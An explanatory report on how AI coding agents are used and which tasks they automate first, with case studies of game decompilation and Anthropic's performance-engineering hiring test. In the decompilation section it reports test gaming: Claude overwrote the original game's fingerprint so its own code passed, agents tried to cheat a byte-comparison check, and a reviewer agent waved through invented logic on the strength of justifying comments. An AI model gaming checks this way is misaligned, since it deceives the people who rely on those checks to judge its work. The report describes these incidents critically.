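Benchmark scores measure how well a model does tasks that researchers have chosen. They don't show which tasks programmers give to AI, because programmers may keep a task that a model could do or hand over one that it does badly. To measure actual use, companies that run models can count what their users ask for, GitHub can count the changes that agents propose, and researchers can search public repositories for AI-written code.

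### Counting AI-written code

The largest count is GitHub's annual *Octoverse* report (2026), which covers the year to 30 September 2026. It counts pull requests, proposed changes that someone must accept before they become part of a project. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of September's pull requests, up from 17% in March. The number of agent-drafted pull requests rose about sixfold, to 110 million.

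GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so 40% is a minimum. The sixfold rise to 110 million agent pull requests implies about 18 million in March. Pull requests with no sign of an agent also grew, from roughly 90 million in March to as many as 165 million by September. Programmers are unlikely to have started writing that much more by hand within six months, so undetected agents probably account for part of the growth.

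AI coding agents are hard to detect because they leave different traces. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, reports that some agents use their own accounts, others sign their work, and many make changes under the developer's name without leaving a trace. Counts that rely on one kind of trace therefore miss much of the agents' use.

In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions from the code itself, so they didn't need traces. They applied it to 80 million commits (saved changes) that 200,000 developers made between 2018 and 2024. The classifier works only for Python, so the results can't be used to compare languages, and the data end before coding agents became common.

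In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects across programming languages for traces of coding agents. They estimated that between 22% and 29% had adopted one, only months after these tools appeared. A later study of newly created projects, *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), found agents nearly everywhere and many projects that agents had built almost entirely.

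*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) covers 25,264 agent pull requests in 2,361 projects and reports that a small minority of the projects used agents intensively. The total for any programming language may therefore come mostly from a few projects that use agents heavily.

### Comparing use with the amount of work

Suppose that web interfaces make up 30% of what programmers ask AI to do. This seems to support the frequency explanation, because web code is very common in training data. But if web interfaces also make up 30% of all programming, people use AI for them no more than for the average task. A model that was equally useful for everything would produce the same figure. This is the base-rate problem, and solving it requires a comparison with the amount of work:

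relative use = share of AI use / share of all programming work.

The following numbers are invented.

| Kind of work | Share of programming work | Share of AI use | Relative use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web interfaces | 30% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Control software for machines | 5% | 1% | 0.2 |
| AI research engineering | 1% | 2% | 2.0 |
| Everything else | 64% | 67% | 1.0 |

Building web interfaces accounts for 15 times as much AI use as AI research engineering, but AI research engineers use AI twice as much per hour of work as web programmers do.

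Few records include both shares. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the Economic Index, a series on what people use Claude for. The June 2026 edition compares use with US employment (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examines 207,000 research sessions from August and September, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) gives the shares for data analysis.

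| Kind of work | Share of Claude use | Share of work | Relative use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical jobs | about 30% | 4% of US employment | 7.5 |
| Management | 4% | 7% of US employment | 0.6 |
| Data analysis by researchers, in chat | 33.7% | 27.6% of research time | 1.2 |
| Data analysis by researchers, in Claude Code | 48.1% | 27.6% of research time | 1.7 |

The 7.5 figure probably overstates how much more programmers use AI than other workers do. Anthropic sorts sessions by task, while employment data groups people by job, so a manager who asks Claude for a script adds to computing's share of use but not to its share of employment. Claude may also attract more programmers than other AI products do. Even so, the gap is large enough that programming almost certainly receives more AI use than its share of work would predict. The figure compares programming with other work,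 so it does not show which programming tasks AI automated first.

The figures for researchers compare tasks within one profession. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, a language model rated how well AI could do each research task. The top fifth of tasks received two to four times as much use relative to the time researchers spend on them. The bottom fifth, mostly physical work, received almost none. So people give AI more of the work it is good at. But all three explanations predict this, since they differ on why AI is good at a task.

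The adoption rate that Robbes and colleagues measured is the closest thing to a base-rate comparison for programming languages, because it divides by the number of projects. They found adopters across diverse languages and topics, and among both young and mature projects. This is evidence against a strict version of the frequency explanation, in which agents would spread through Python and JavaScript before reaching anything else. It is weaker evidence about very rare languages, or about specialised code that companies keep private.

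A sample of only AI-written code can't provide a base rate. *Repository and Issue Characteristics of Early GenAI Adopters on GitHub* (2026) therefore compares repositories that contain instructions for an AI tool with repositories that don't, all from the same group of enthusiastic early users.

Use may also be spreading to less common tasks. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations on Claude's website in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026. But part of that fall could be due to programmers leaving the website. Anthropic (2026) notes in its March 2026 edition that coding was moving from the website to automated workflows that call the model directly.

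### What models choose when nobody tells them

Programmers sometimes let the model choose the language or library, so its tendencies affect the resulting code. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* describes a test with five projects that call for a fast language such as C, C++ or Rust. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. Some models, including Claude Haiku 3.5, used Python most for four of the five projects.

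Python makes up about 20% of the tokens in the open collections that Raihan and colleagues counted. The models chose it for more than half of these projects, although it suited none of them well. If they had chosen languages in proportion to their frequency in public code, they would have picked Python much less often.

A model can exaggerate differences in frequency by favouring the most likely option. If half of the similar projects in the training data use Python, a quarter use C++ and a quarter use Rust, a model that reproduces those shares will choose Python half the time, while one that always takes the most likely option will choose it every time. Most models fall somewhere in between. The study suggests another cause, that AI companies favour Python when they select pre-training data or encourage it in post-training. The bias would then come partly from those companies' decisions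 and not only from what programmers have published.

The models in this test are old by late-2026 standards, and a programmer can override their choice of language by naming one. The models' tendency to pick familiar libraries is harder to override, because a programmer may not know the alternatives.

### Whether popular tools become more popular

Models write better code with popular tools and tend to choose them, which could create a feedback loop. More programmers would adopt those tools, and their code would enter the next model's training data, making the tools even more common there.

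The earlier comparisons of languages and libraries support the first step, at least for models without tools. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025), named after the tendency of the successful to become more successful, calls the lower success rates in niche languages an "AI Productivity Tax". But the loop also requires programmers to switch languages or libraries because of these lower rates. The study does not show that they do, and it acknowledges that other factors, such as how fast a program runs, still affect the choice.

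In *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)*, GitHub argues that programmers are already switching to languages that are convenient to use with AI. As a sign of this, it points to TypeScript, which overtook Python and JavaScript in August 2025 to become the most used language on the site. TypeScript is JavaScript with added labels for the kind of data each part of a program handles.

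It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* gives the growth in contributors over the year, and those numbers don't fit a loop in which popularity alone drives the increase.

| Language | Contributors added | Growth | Implied number a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | over 1,000,000 | 66.6% | about 1.5 million |
| Python | about 850,000 | 48.8% | about 1.7 million |
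| JavaScript | about 427,000 | 24.8% | about 1.7 million |

TypeScript apparently started the year behind the other two languages and grew fastest. If AI caused this growth, it may be because type checkers can use TypeScript's labels to catch errors in a model's code, and because a model can apply most of what it learned from JavaScript code. Those two reasons would then explain the change better than training data frequency does. But AI may have had little to do with it, since GitHub's figures don't compare programmers who use AI with those who don't.

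Daniotti and colleagues found evidence against a feedback loop in library use. Programmers who took up AI began using more libraries that were new to them, and more new combinations of libraries. But this doesn't settle the question. If ten programmers each add the same popular charting library, all ten have tried something new, but their projects have become more alike.

Language rankings show little sign of narrowing so far. In the October 2026 edition of the TIOBE popularity index, the top ten changed little, while R rose and Julia returned to the top 20, according to Slashdot's *Programming Language Popularity Increases for R, Julia, and Rust (but Not Go)* (2026). A feedback loop through training data might take years to appear in such rankings. It could also weaken as agents improve, because programmers have less reason to avoid a language that an agent can learn from its documentation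 and compiler.

### Use, delegation and success

A programmer delegates a repair to AI by asking an agent to fix an error and accepting the result, though the fix may still be wrong. Asking a model only to explain the error message is use without delegation. Records of use, delegation and success can therefore show different patterns. In January 2026, Anthropic began reporting separate measures of how much autonomy people give Claude and how often it succeeds (Anthropic, 2026).

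The June edition of the Economic Index rates Claude's autonomy from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Sessions that produced scripts or snippets of code scored 0.53 points higher in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, than in its other products. Across all kinds of output, the difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of that came from people delegating more of the work on the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of tasks. People gave Claude the most autonomy when it was building things like apps, websites and games, and the least for calculations and translations, which leave few choices to make. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a task resists automation, since a calculation that Claude completes in full scores low when the request already determines the answer.

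Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. The people giving instructions for rare, specialised work are often experts, so they may be able to delegate a task that a beginner could not, even if the model has seen few examples of it.

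Surveys show which tasks programmers still tend to do themselves. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) covers more than 30,000 respondents, who mainly used AI to write code in familiar areas (67%) and to fix bugs (61%). Only 20% used it to release, run or repair production systems, the live software that customers depend on. "Familiar" here means familiar to the programmer, which is different from frequent in training data. The base-rate problem also applies, because these percentages count people, some of whom may never work on production systems.

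If the gap is real, frequency and checkability could both help explain it. Public code contains little of what happens inside a company's live systems, and a failed experiment on those systems can interrupt a service, so an agent can't keep trying until something works. Programmers may also be reluctant to give an agent access to live systems, however capable it is.

The late-2026 records show much more delegation but provide little evidence of how often it succeeds. The Octoverse totals measure activity, and EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that they don't assess software quality. An agent's draft may also need heavy revision before anyone accepts it. Rojas reports that 87% of agent-started pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of others, so reviewers may have more to check.

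Anthropic's staff have run into the same limit. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. This ratio doesn't measure the agents' share of the work, since one person can run several at once and much of their output may be of little value. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so they have begun building tools to monitor the agents instead. When human attention is this scarce, people have a strong reason to delegate tasks that a machine can check, whether or not those tasks are common.

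## Rebuilding video game source code

Some hobbyists rebuild the unpublished source code of old video games from the finished product. Very few people do this work, but a machine can check it exactly. AI agents went from helping with single functions in 2025 to doing most of the work on whole games by autumn 2026. This task would have been automated late if AI automated programming tasks strictly in order of how many people do them.

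### How matching decompilation works

A game cartridge holds machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. The game's developers wrote source code in a language such as C, and a program called a compiler translated it into machine code. Compiling discards names, comments and much of the structure, so nobody can recover the original source by running the compiler backwards. In matching decompilation, a programmer guesses the source, compiles the guess and compares the result with the game. The guess succeeds only if every byte matches.

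The programmer Chris Lewis spent almost two years rebuilding the source code of Snowboard Kids 2, a Nintendo 64 racing game. Lewis's *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* (2025) includes a function of eleven instructions, five of which perform its main task.

| Bytes in the game | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 84840000 | `lh $a0, 0x0($a0)` | Load a number from memory |
| 28820004 | `slti $v0, $a0, 0x4` | Test whether it is below 4 |
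| 54400001 | `bnel $v0, $zero, …` | If so, carry out the next instruction, otherwise skip it |
| 24040004 | `addiu $a0, $zero, 0x4` | Replace the number with 4 |
| 0C015D59 | `jal func_80057564_58164` | Pass the number to another function |

The work has four steps.

1. A tool called a disassembler turns the bytes into the readable instructions in the second column.
2. The programmer works out what they do and writes C code that does the same. Here the function raises any number below 4 to 4 and passes it on:

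```c
void func_800B0858_1DD908(s16 *arg0) {
    if (*arg0 < 4) {
        func_80057564_58164(4);
    } else {
        func_80057564_58164(*arg0);
    }
}
```

3. The programmer compiles this with the compiler and settings that the original developers probably used. Lewis inferred an old version of the GCC compiler from patterns in the instructions.
4. Another tool compares the two sets of bytes. If the guess had tested for numbers below 5, the second row of the table would end in 05 instead of 04, and the match would fail.

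A guess can also behave correctly and still fail to match, perhaps because the compiler kept a number in a different register, one of the processor's small storage slots. The programmer then rewrites the C code and tries again. Even a match doesn't reveal a function's purpose. For example, the programmer can't tell from these bytes why the game needs a number of at least 4.

### From assistant to unattended agent

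In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), the developer of decomp.dev, a site that tracked these projects, says that before AI, a moderately large game took several active volunteers years to rebuild. In 2025, Lewis still chose the functions to work on and used agents as research assistants. The agents could recognise an audio routine in 2,000 lines of instructions, but they miscalculated positions in memory and repeatedly broke the rules of the 1989 version of C. Lewis judged that relying on an agent alone was a long way off.

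*The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* describes how Lewis let Claude work without supervision later that year. A script picked the function that looked easiest, and Claude wrote C code, compiled it, compared the bytes with the original and saved any match. Claude was instructed to give up if it was making no progress after about ten attempts. The project advanced more in three weeks than in the previous three months, and the matched share of the code soon rose from about 25% to 58%.

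Progress then stalled near 75%. By early January 2026, 157 of the game's 2,995 functions were left, and six weeks later 124 still remained, according to Lewis's *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*. Claude mostly gave up on functions with over 1,000 instructions and had trouble with graphics and matrix calculations. Neither Lewis nor Claude could match one function of only 86 instructions in months of trying, even though Lewis knew that it calculated an inverse square root. Automation was slow here even though an exact check was available throughout.

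The check was less helpful here because a guess that matches 95% of the bytes isn't necessarily closer to the original than one that matches 90%. Lewis also tried a permuter, a program that makes millions of small random changes to the code and keeps those that raise the score. It sometimes raised the score by deleting a function call that the original contained, and Claude then treated the resulting oddities as clues. Lewis eventually removed the permuter.

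Another hobbyist's test suggests that the difficult functions were not limited to one game. gambiconf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* (2026) took 60 functions of varying difficulty from a Game Boy Advance game and a Nintendo 64 game. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using conventional tools and limited to 12 attempts per function, matched an average of 74% over three runs. It failed to match 12 of the functions in every run, although some of these failures came from strict time limits.

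Newer models and human experts finished decompiling Snowboard Kids 2 in spring 2026. In *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled*, Lewis credits four community members with important work on the last ten functions and considers their help more important than any model. Lewis then decompiled the first Snowboard Kids and compared the two projects in *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days* (2026). The last row is derived from the two above it.

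| | Snowboard Kids 2 | Snowboard Kids |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | GCC, open source | IDO, closed source |
| Functions | 2,995 | 2,145 |
| Days | 596 | 84 |
| Functions per day | 5 | 26 |

AI was only part of the reason for the fivefold increase. Lewis had almost two years of practice by then and began the second project with better tools. Experts stepped in on about 4.8% of the commits that matched functions. Lewis also points out that a motivated human team with the right expertise can be just as fast, since the decompilation of Pilotwings 64 took 74 days. That game has 16% fewer functions but more code. These are calendar days, which don't measure how many hours people worked on either game.

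### A shooter rebuilt without a check, then with one

The strongest evidence that the check mattered comes from a much larger game. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes rebuilding a first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies it as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009). In the first month, three agents wrote C++ code while a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game, which started, showed its menu and loaded maps.

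The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out parts they thought unnecessary. They had also replaced simple memory reads with table lookups that were orders of magnitude slower. The reviewer let these changes through, partly because the agents had justified them in comments, which the reviewer accepted without checking the original game. Heumann concluded that nobody had properly defined "correct" and added an automatic check that compared each function with the original and returned only pass or fail.

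Tom's Hardware reports that after three months, 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched byte for byte. Heumann estimates that the project used 600 to 700 billion tokens, which cost about €1,200 through subscriptions and would otherwise have cost at least $200,000. The first month and the next two aren't a controlled comparison, because the later work also had more time and more agents. But Heumann had believed the code was good because the menu worked, and learned otherwise only from a stricter comparison.

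The agents first tried to cheat the new check. Claude also cheated in Lewis's project when it couldn't match a function, replacing the stored fingerprint of the original game with that of its own version so that the comparison passed. Lewis had to undo everything that followed, and then blocked changes to the file containing the fingerprint. Agents can also satisfy an exact check by copying the original machine instructions into the C program, which reproduces the bytes without recovering any source code.

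### Why decomp.dev closed its index

On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev announced that it was closing. Its developer, named as Luke Street in GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken*, had created the site in 2024 to show the progress of projects as a percentage and motivate volunteers. The site switched off its public index and stopped accepting new projects, but the pages of existing projects stayed online, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*. This change was narrower than the one in Koebler's headline, which describes the community itself shutting down because AI made the work too easy.

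Street doesn't think AI is the main problem and acknowledges that it can speed up decompilation considerably with good guidance and review. Street objects to how some people use it. Some copy an unfinished volunteer project, "finish" it with AI and contribute little to the original. Others rush out a barely working port (a version of the game for another machine) from code that volunteers are still decompiling. In the passages that VGC quotes in *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Street writes that decompilation was primarily a way to learn how a game works, and that porting is much easier.

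The percentage was a reasonable measure of understanding when people had to work out each function to raise it. Once agents could raise it without anyone understanding the code, it became what Street calls "a hollow numbers game". Early 2026 models also needed many corrections because they often wrote code that produced the right bytes but that no game developer would plausibly have written.

Even a completed project leaves work that the check can't measure. When Snowboard Kids 2 reached 100%, many functions still had automatically generated names like the one in the example, and the structure of the data still needed tidying. Claude can do some of this too. While documenting the game's code, it helped Lewis find a cheat code that nobody had known about. But a person still has to judge whether the names and explanations are right.

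### Karpathy's argument about checkability

Karpathy made the general argument in a November 2025 blog post, *Verifiability*, soon after finding coding agents of little use on nanochat, his own code for training a small chatbot. He argued that conventional software automates what a programmer can specify in exact rules, while neural networks automate what someone can verify, because they can practise it by trial and error. Such practice requires that the model can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic score. Without it, the model's ability depends on imitating human examples or on skills carrying over from other tasks. He expected verifiability to be the best guide to which tasks AI would automate first.

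Matching decompilation meets all three conditions. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) also treats the pass-or-fail comparison as the main reason the work suits agents. But Karpathy's argument is mainly about practice during training, whereas Heumann and Lewis used the check with models that were already trained. AI companies haven't said publicly whether they train their models on decompilation, so these projects show only that a check helps an agent correct itself.

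Byte comparison also can't explain why the change came in 2025 and 2026, because hobbyists had been doing it for years. Conventional programs could use the same comparison, but they matched few functions. In gambiconf's test, they matched none of the 30 Game Boy Advance functions and four or five of the 30 Nintendo 64 functions. When Lewis ran a conventional decompiler on 1,830 functions from Snowboard Kids, 17 matched. The change came when models became good enough at guessing the source code for repeated checking to be useful. TechSpot adds that volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the games that made headlines, so AI was often finishing their work.

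### Making a rare task common

The frequency explanation still holds here because decompilation is more common in training data than one would expect from the number of people who do it. Volunteers publish their source code, and they had fully decompiled well-known games such as Super Mario 64 before agents could do the work. Agents also did well where the answer was already online. More than a hundred pieces of Snowboard Kids came from a Nintendo library whose code is publicly available, and the main difficulty was getting the agents to use it instead of starting from scratch. The agents did worse with the quirks of the closed IDO compiler, but Lewis also did worse with them.

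AI companies can also produce as many training examples as they like. Recovering source code from machine code is hard, but compiling source code is automatic and takes little compute. A company can compile any C function from a public project, then train a model to recover the source from the machine code. Compiling a million functions at four optimisation levels gives four million training pairs.

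*LLM4Decompile* (Tan, Luo and colleagues, 2024) did this early on. The researchers trained models with 1 to 33 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of C code paired with the instructions it compiles to. In their first results, the models turned about 21% of the test functions back into working C code, roughly 50% more functions than GPT-4 did. The code only had to pass tests, which is an easier standard than a byte-for-byte match.

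The same method works for other tasks that reverse something a program can easily do. A program can insert a bug into working code or delete a function, and the model learns to repair the bug or write the function back. A task with few examples on GitHub may therefore have millions in a company's training data. The developer gets the question, the answer and often the check from the same source, which makes frequency and checkability hard to separate. The method is less useful for work such as designing an experiment, since no simple program can turn a good result back into the question that led to it.

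Recent progress probably isn't explained by models memorising games' source code. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, which tests models on compiled versions of private programs. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the challenges in one attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the programs are private, the models are unlikely to have seen their source code, although they may have been trained on many similar pairs of source and compiled code.

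Heumann's first month suggests how the explanations might fit together. The agents had seen so much ordinary C++ that they could write readable code for a game whose source they had probably never seen. But that familiarity also led them to write what a typical game might do, so they needed the comparison with the original to find out what this game did.

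## Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers

Performance engineers rewrite programs to run faster on a particular machine. At an AI company, the machine is usually an accelerator, a chip that does the arithmetic for training and running models. Few people do this work, and companies publish little of the code. But as with matching decompilation, a computer can score the result exactly by measuring how long the program takes.

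In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume (2026), a lead on Anthropic's performance optimisation team, describes how the company's models kept catching up with the test he had written to hire performance engineers. In late 2023, Anthropic had secured new chips but had too few people who could use them well, so Hume spent two weeks designing a take-home test. Applicants had four hours and could use AI, as they would in the job. About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of the team. One person in the first batch scored far above the rest and, soon after joining, found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch.

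### The chip and the task

The chip exists only as a Python program that simulates an accelerator somewhat like Google's TPUs. The program counts clock cycles, the chip's basic time steps, and fewer cycles mean a better score. In *anthropic performance takehome*, the engineer trirpi lists what the chip can do in one cycle.

| Unit | Operations per cycle | What each operation does |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar arithmetic | 12 | Calculates with single numbers |
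| Vector arithmetic | 6 | Does the same calculation on eight numbers at once |
| Load | 2 | Copies data from main memory to scratch memory |
| Store | 2 | Copies data from scratch memory to main memory |
| Flow | 1 | Chooses between two values, or jumps to another part of the program |

Scratch memory is a small, fast store with room for 1,536 numbers, and the chip can calculate only with numbers that are already there. Engineers call the vector operations SIMD, for "single instruction, multiple data". The chip is also a VLIW ("very long instruction word") machine, which means that the programmer decides what happens in the same cycle and writes it all as one long instruction. An ordinary processor works this out for itself while the program runs. The following instruction adds two numbers, multiplies two others and loads a fifth from main memory, all in one cycle:

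```python
{"alu": [("+", 10, 1, 2), ("*", 11, 3, 4)], "load": [("load", 12, 5)]}
```

The numbers are positions in scratch memory, so the first part adds the contents of positions 1 and 2 and puts the sum in position 10.

The task is to speed up a program that moves 256 numbers through a tree. A tree here is a set of 2,047 stored values in 11 levels, with one value at the top and two below each value until the last level. In simplified Python, the program does this:

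```python
for step in range(16):
    for i in range(256):
        number[i] = scramble(number[i] ^ tree[place[i]])
        place[i] = 2 * place[i] + (1 if number[i] % 2 == 0 else 2)
        if place[i] >= 2047:
            place[i] = 0
```

At each step, the program combines a number with the value at its current place in the tree and scrambles the result with a fixed formula. The new number moves down to the left if it is even and to the right if it is odd, and returns to the top after the last level. There are 256 × 16 = 4,096 steps. The slowest starting program takes 147,734 cycles, about 36 per step, because it does one operation per cycle and leaves the other units idle.

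### Two versions and two Claude models

The original chip had several cores that could each run their own program, and applicants had to find a bug in the starting code. By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored higher by handing the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an early copy of Claude Opus 4, and its program was faster than almost everything people had written in four hours.

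The problem was too deep for anyone to exhaust in four hours, so Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a second version there. That version's starting code took 18,532 cycles, already eight times faster than the slowest program (Anthropic, 2026). Hume added new features to the chip and removed the extra cores, which Claude already knew how to use. He also cut the time limit to two hours, mainly because four-hour slots were hard to schedule.

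This version lasted several months, until an early copy of Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour. It stopped there, having concluded, like most applicants, that main memory was too slow to allow further progress. When Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found a way around the limit. After two hours it had matched the best two-hour score by any person, and that person had relied heavily on Claude 4.

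Hume doesn't name the trick, but people who solved the released version describe a limit of this kind. Each of the 4,096 moves needs a value from the tree, and the chip can load two per cycle, so the loads alone seem to take 2,048 cycles. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* and *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026) explain how to avoid half of them. The top four levels of the tree hold only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 values. The program can load these once, keep them in scratch memory and use the flow unit to choose the right one for each number. On the second level, for example, there are only two candidates, and whether the number was even or odd decides between them. Because the numbers return to the top after 11 steps, they pass through these four levels twice. That leaves 8 of the 16 steps with ordinary loads:

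8 × 256 / 2 = 1,024 cycles.

The method stops helping at deeper levels, since a group of eight numbers needs 7 choices on the fourth level and 15 on the fifth, and the chip can make only one such choice per cycle. The remaining work is arranging thousands of operations so that few units sit idle. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* describes a small compiler that does this. It reached 1,498 cycles. Splitting some vector operations among the unused scalar units then cut the count to 1,240, and the final result was 1,218.

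### What more time bought

Hume published these cycle counts when Anthropic released the test to the public in January 2026. The "harness" is an internal Anthropic system that lets a model use far more computing power on one problem.

| Model | Conditions | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in the harness | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Ordinary Claude Code session, about equal to the best person in two hours | 1,790 |
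| Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours in the harness | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than two hours in the harness | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

Opus 4.5 gained only 6% from almost six times as much time in the harness. People seem to gain more from extra time. The fastest human solution without a time limit was substantially better than 1,363 cycles, though Anthropic won't say by how much. So how people and the model rank depends on the time limit.

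A short time limit favours the model partly because applicants typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem. For the same reason, Hume rejected the suggestion that applicants should have to beat Claude while using it. He expected them to lag behind, working out what Claude had already done, so their best strategy might be just to watch.

### The data-movement problem

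For a third version, Hume chose one of the hardest optimisations he had done at Anthropic, which was transposing data (turning the rows of a grid into columns) without causing bank conflicts. A bank conflict occurs when a program sends one of a chip's memory banks more requests than it can handle at once, so the program has to wait.

Opus 4.5 found a solution that Hume had not thought of, rearranging the whole calculation so that the data no longer needed transposing. This approach would not have worked in the real case, so Hume changed the problem to rule it out. Opus 4.5 then made progress but missed the most efficient solution. When Hume gave it a longer thinking budget, it solved the problem and was able to use the tricks for avoiding bank conflicts.

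Hume concluded that he had picked the wrong problem. He had worked out his solution from first principles, but engineers on many kinds of hardware have struggled with transposition and bank conflicts, so Claude had plenty of training data to draw on. A problem can be rare at any one company and still be common in public writing, so the frequency explanation would predict early automation for such a task even if it looks highly specialised to the person doing it.

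However, Opus 4.5 did more than recall a known trick. It worked out how to avoid the transposition by analysing this particular program. With the same training data, it succeeded only when it was allowed to think more, so the widely known techniques may have been necessary but were not enough.

### Puzzles with an odd instruction set

Hume then looked for a kind of problem "sufficiently out of distribution", meaning unlike those in Claude's training data. He took the idea from the programming games of the studio Zachtronics. In one, *Shenzhen I/O*, the player splits a program across several chips that each hold about ten instructions and can store only one or two numbers. Good players save storage by letting the part of the program that is running represent information. For example, a program can track whether a light is on by running one loop while it is on and another while it is off, without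 storing a number.

In the new test, applicants solve puzzles with a tiny, restrictive instruction set, using as few instructions as possible. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle, which was of medium difficulty. Hume wrote more and checked that colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than he did could still beat Opus 4.5. Early scores matched the quality of applicants' past work.

The drawback is that the test no longer looks like the job, although resemblance to real work was one of Hume's original aims. He says the first test worked because it "resembled real work" and the new one works because it "simulates novel work". The original didn't fully represent the job either. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* lists several omissions, such as instructions that take more than one cycle and the effects of a cache, a fast memory that real chips fill automatically.

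Hume also writes that the work Anthropic's performance engineers now do includes difficult debugging, designing systems, working out how to verify that the systems are correct, and making Claude's code simpler. He found these tasks hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background. Much of the work left to people is therefore hard to score, as the checkability explanation predicts, but Hume doesn't suggest that it is rare.

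### Was novelty the reason?

The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* states as fact that Claude fails the new puzzles because such tasks barely appear in its training data. This explanation is Hume's inference, and he reports no experiment that tests it against other causes.

An unfamiliar instruction set can't be the whole reason the new puzzles are hard. Hume invented the original chip too, so Opus 4 had never seen code for it, yet the model beat almost every applicant. It could reuse general methods for packing instructions and working on eight numbers at once, and the tree task came from a classic optimisation problem in machine learning. This fits the transfer explanation and suggests that the new puzzles are hard because those methods don't apply. Familiar methods can also mislead a model. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public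 Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, models suggested changes that might speed up a real processor but made no sense on the simulated chip.

The puzzles also give less feedback than the original test, which came with a viewer that showed every instruction as it ran. The new starting code only checks whether a solution is valid. Hume left out debugging tools so that applicants would have to build them or ask a model to. Agents have succeeded in very unusual programming languages once they could build such tools, but their programs only had to work. The generators they wrote produced enormous programs, which would score badly in a test of brevity. A program that searches through short solutions might do better, but Hume doesn't say whether Opus 4.5 tried one.

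It is also impossible to tell from a valid solution how much shorter it could be. This mattered in the second version of the test, where Opus 4.5 gave up until Hume told it what was possible. He doesn't report whether he gave it a target for the puzzles, or whether it had the longer thinking budget it had used to solve the data-movement problem.

In an earlier attempt in 2023, Hume based an interview question on a niche problem from work because Claude models already knew a lot about the common tasks in Anthropic's existing questions. The new question needed more reasoning than knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second, and both models came out in 2024. So even if one generation of models fails a problem because it is unfamiliar, the next may solve it.

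A better experiment would give Opus 4.5 the same puzzles in a familiar instruction set and in the unusual one, with the same tools and thinking time. If it failed only in the unusual one, the notation would be the obstacle. If it failed in both, the likely obstacle would be the kind of reasoning the puzzles require, or the difficulty of finding the shortest program.

### Later models on the released test

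The released test starts from the slowest program but uses the second version's chip, so its cycle counts are comparable with Hume's. Researchers soon adopted it as a benchmark. The results below come from *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), and *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, Paradigm's guide to a public leaderboard.

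| Source | Model | Method | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenEvolve, a fixed search procedure | 2,740 |
| Qu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | One agent | 1,350 |
| Qu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Four agents | 1,103 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 1,615 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Codex | 1,667 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | AEvo, 100 rounds | 1,138 |
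| Paradigm | GLM 5.2 | 3 hours | 1,990 |
| Paradigm | GLM 5.2 | 48 hours | 1,404 |
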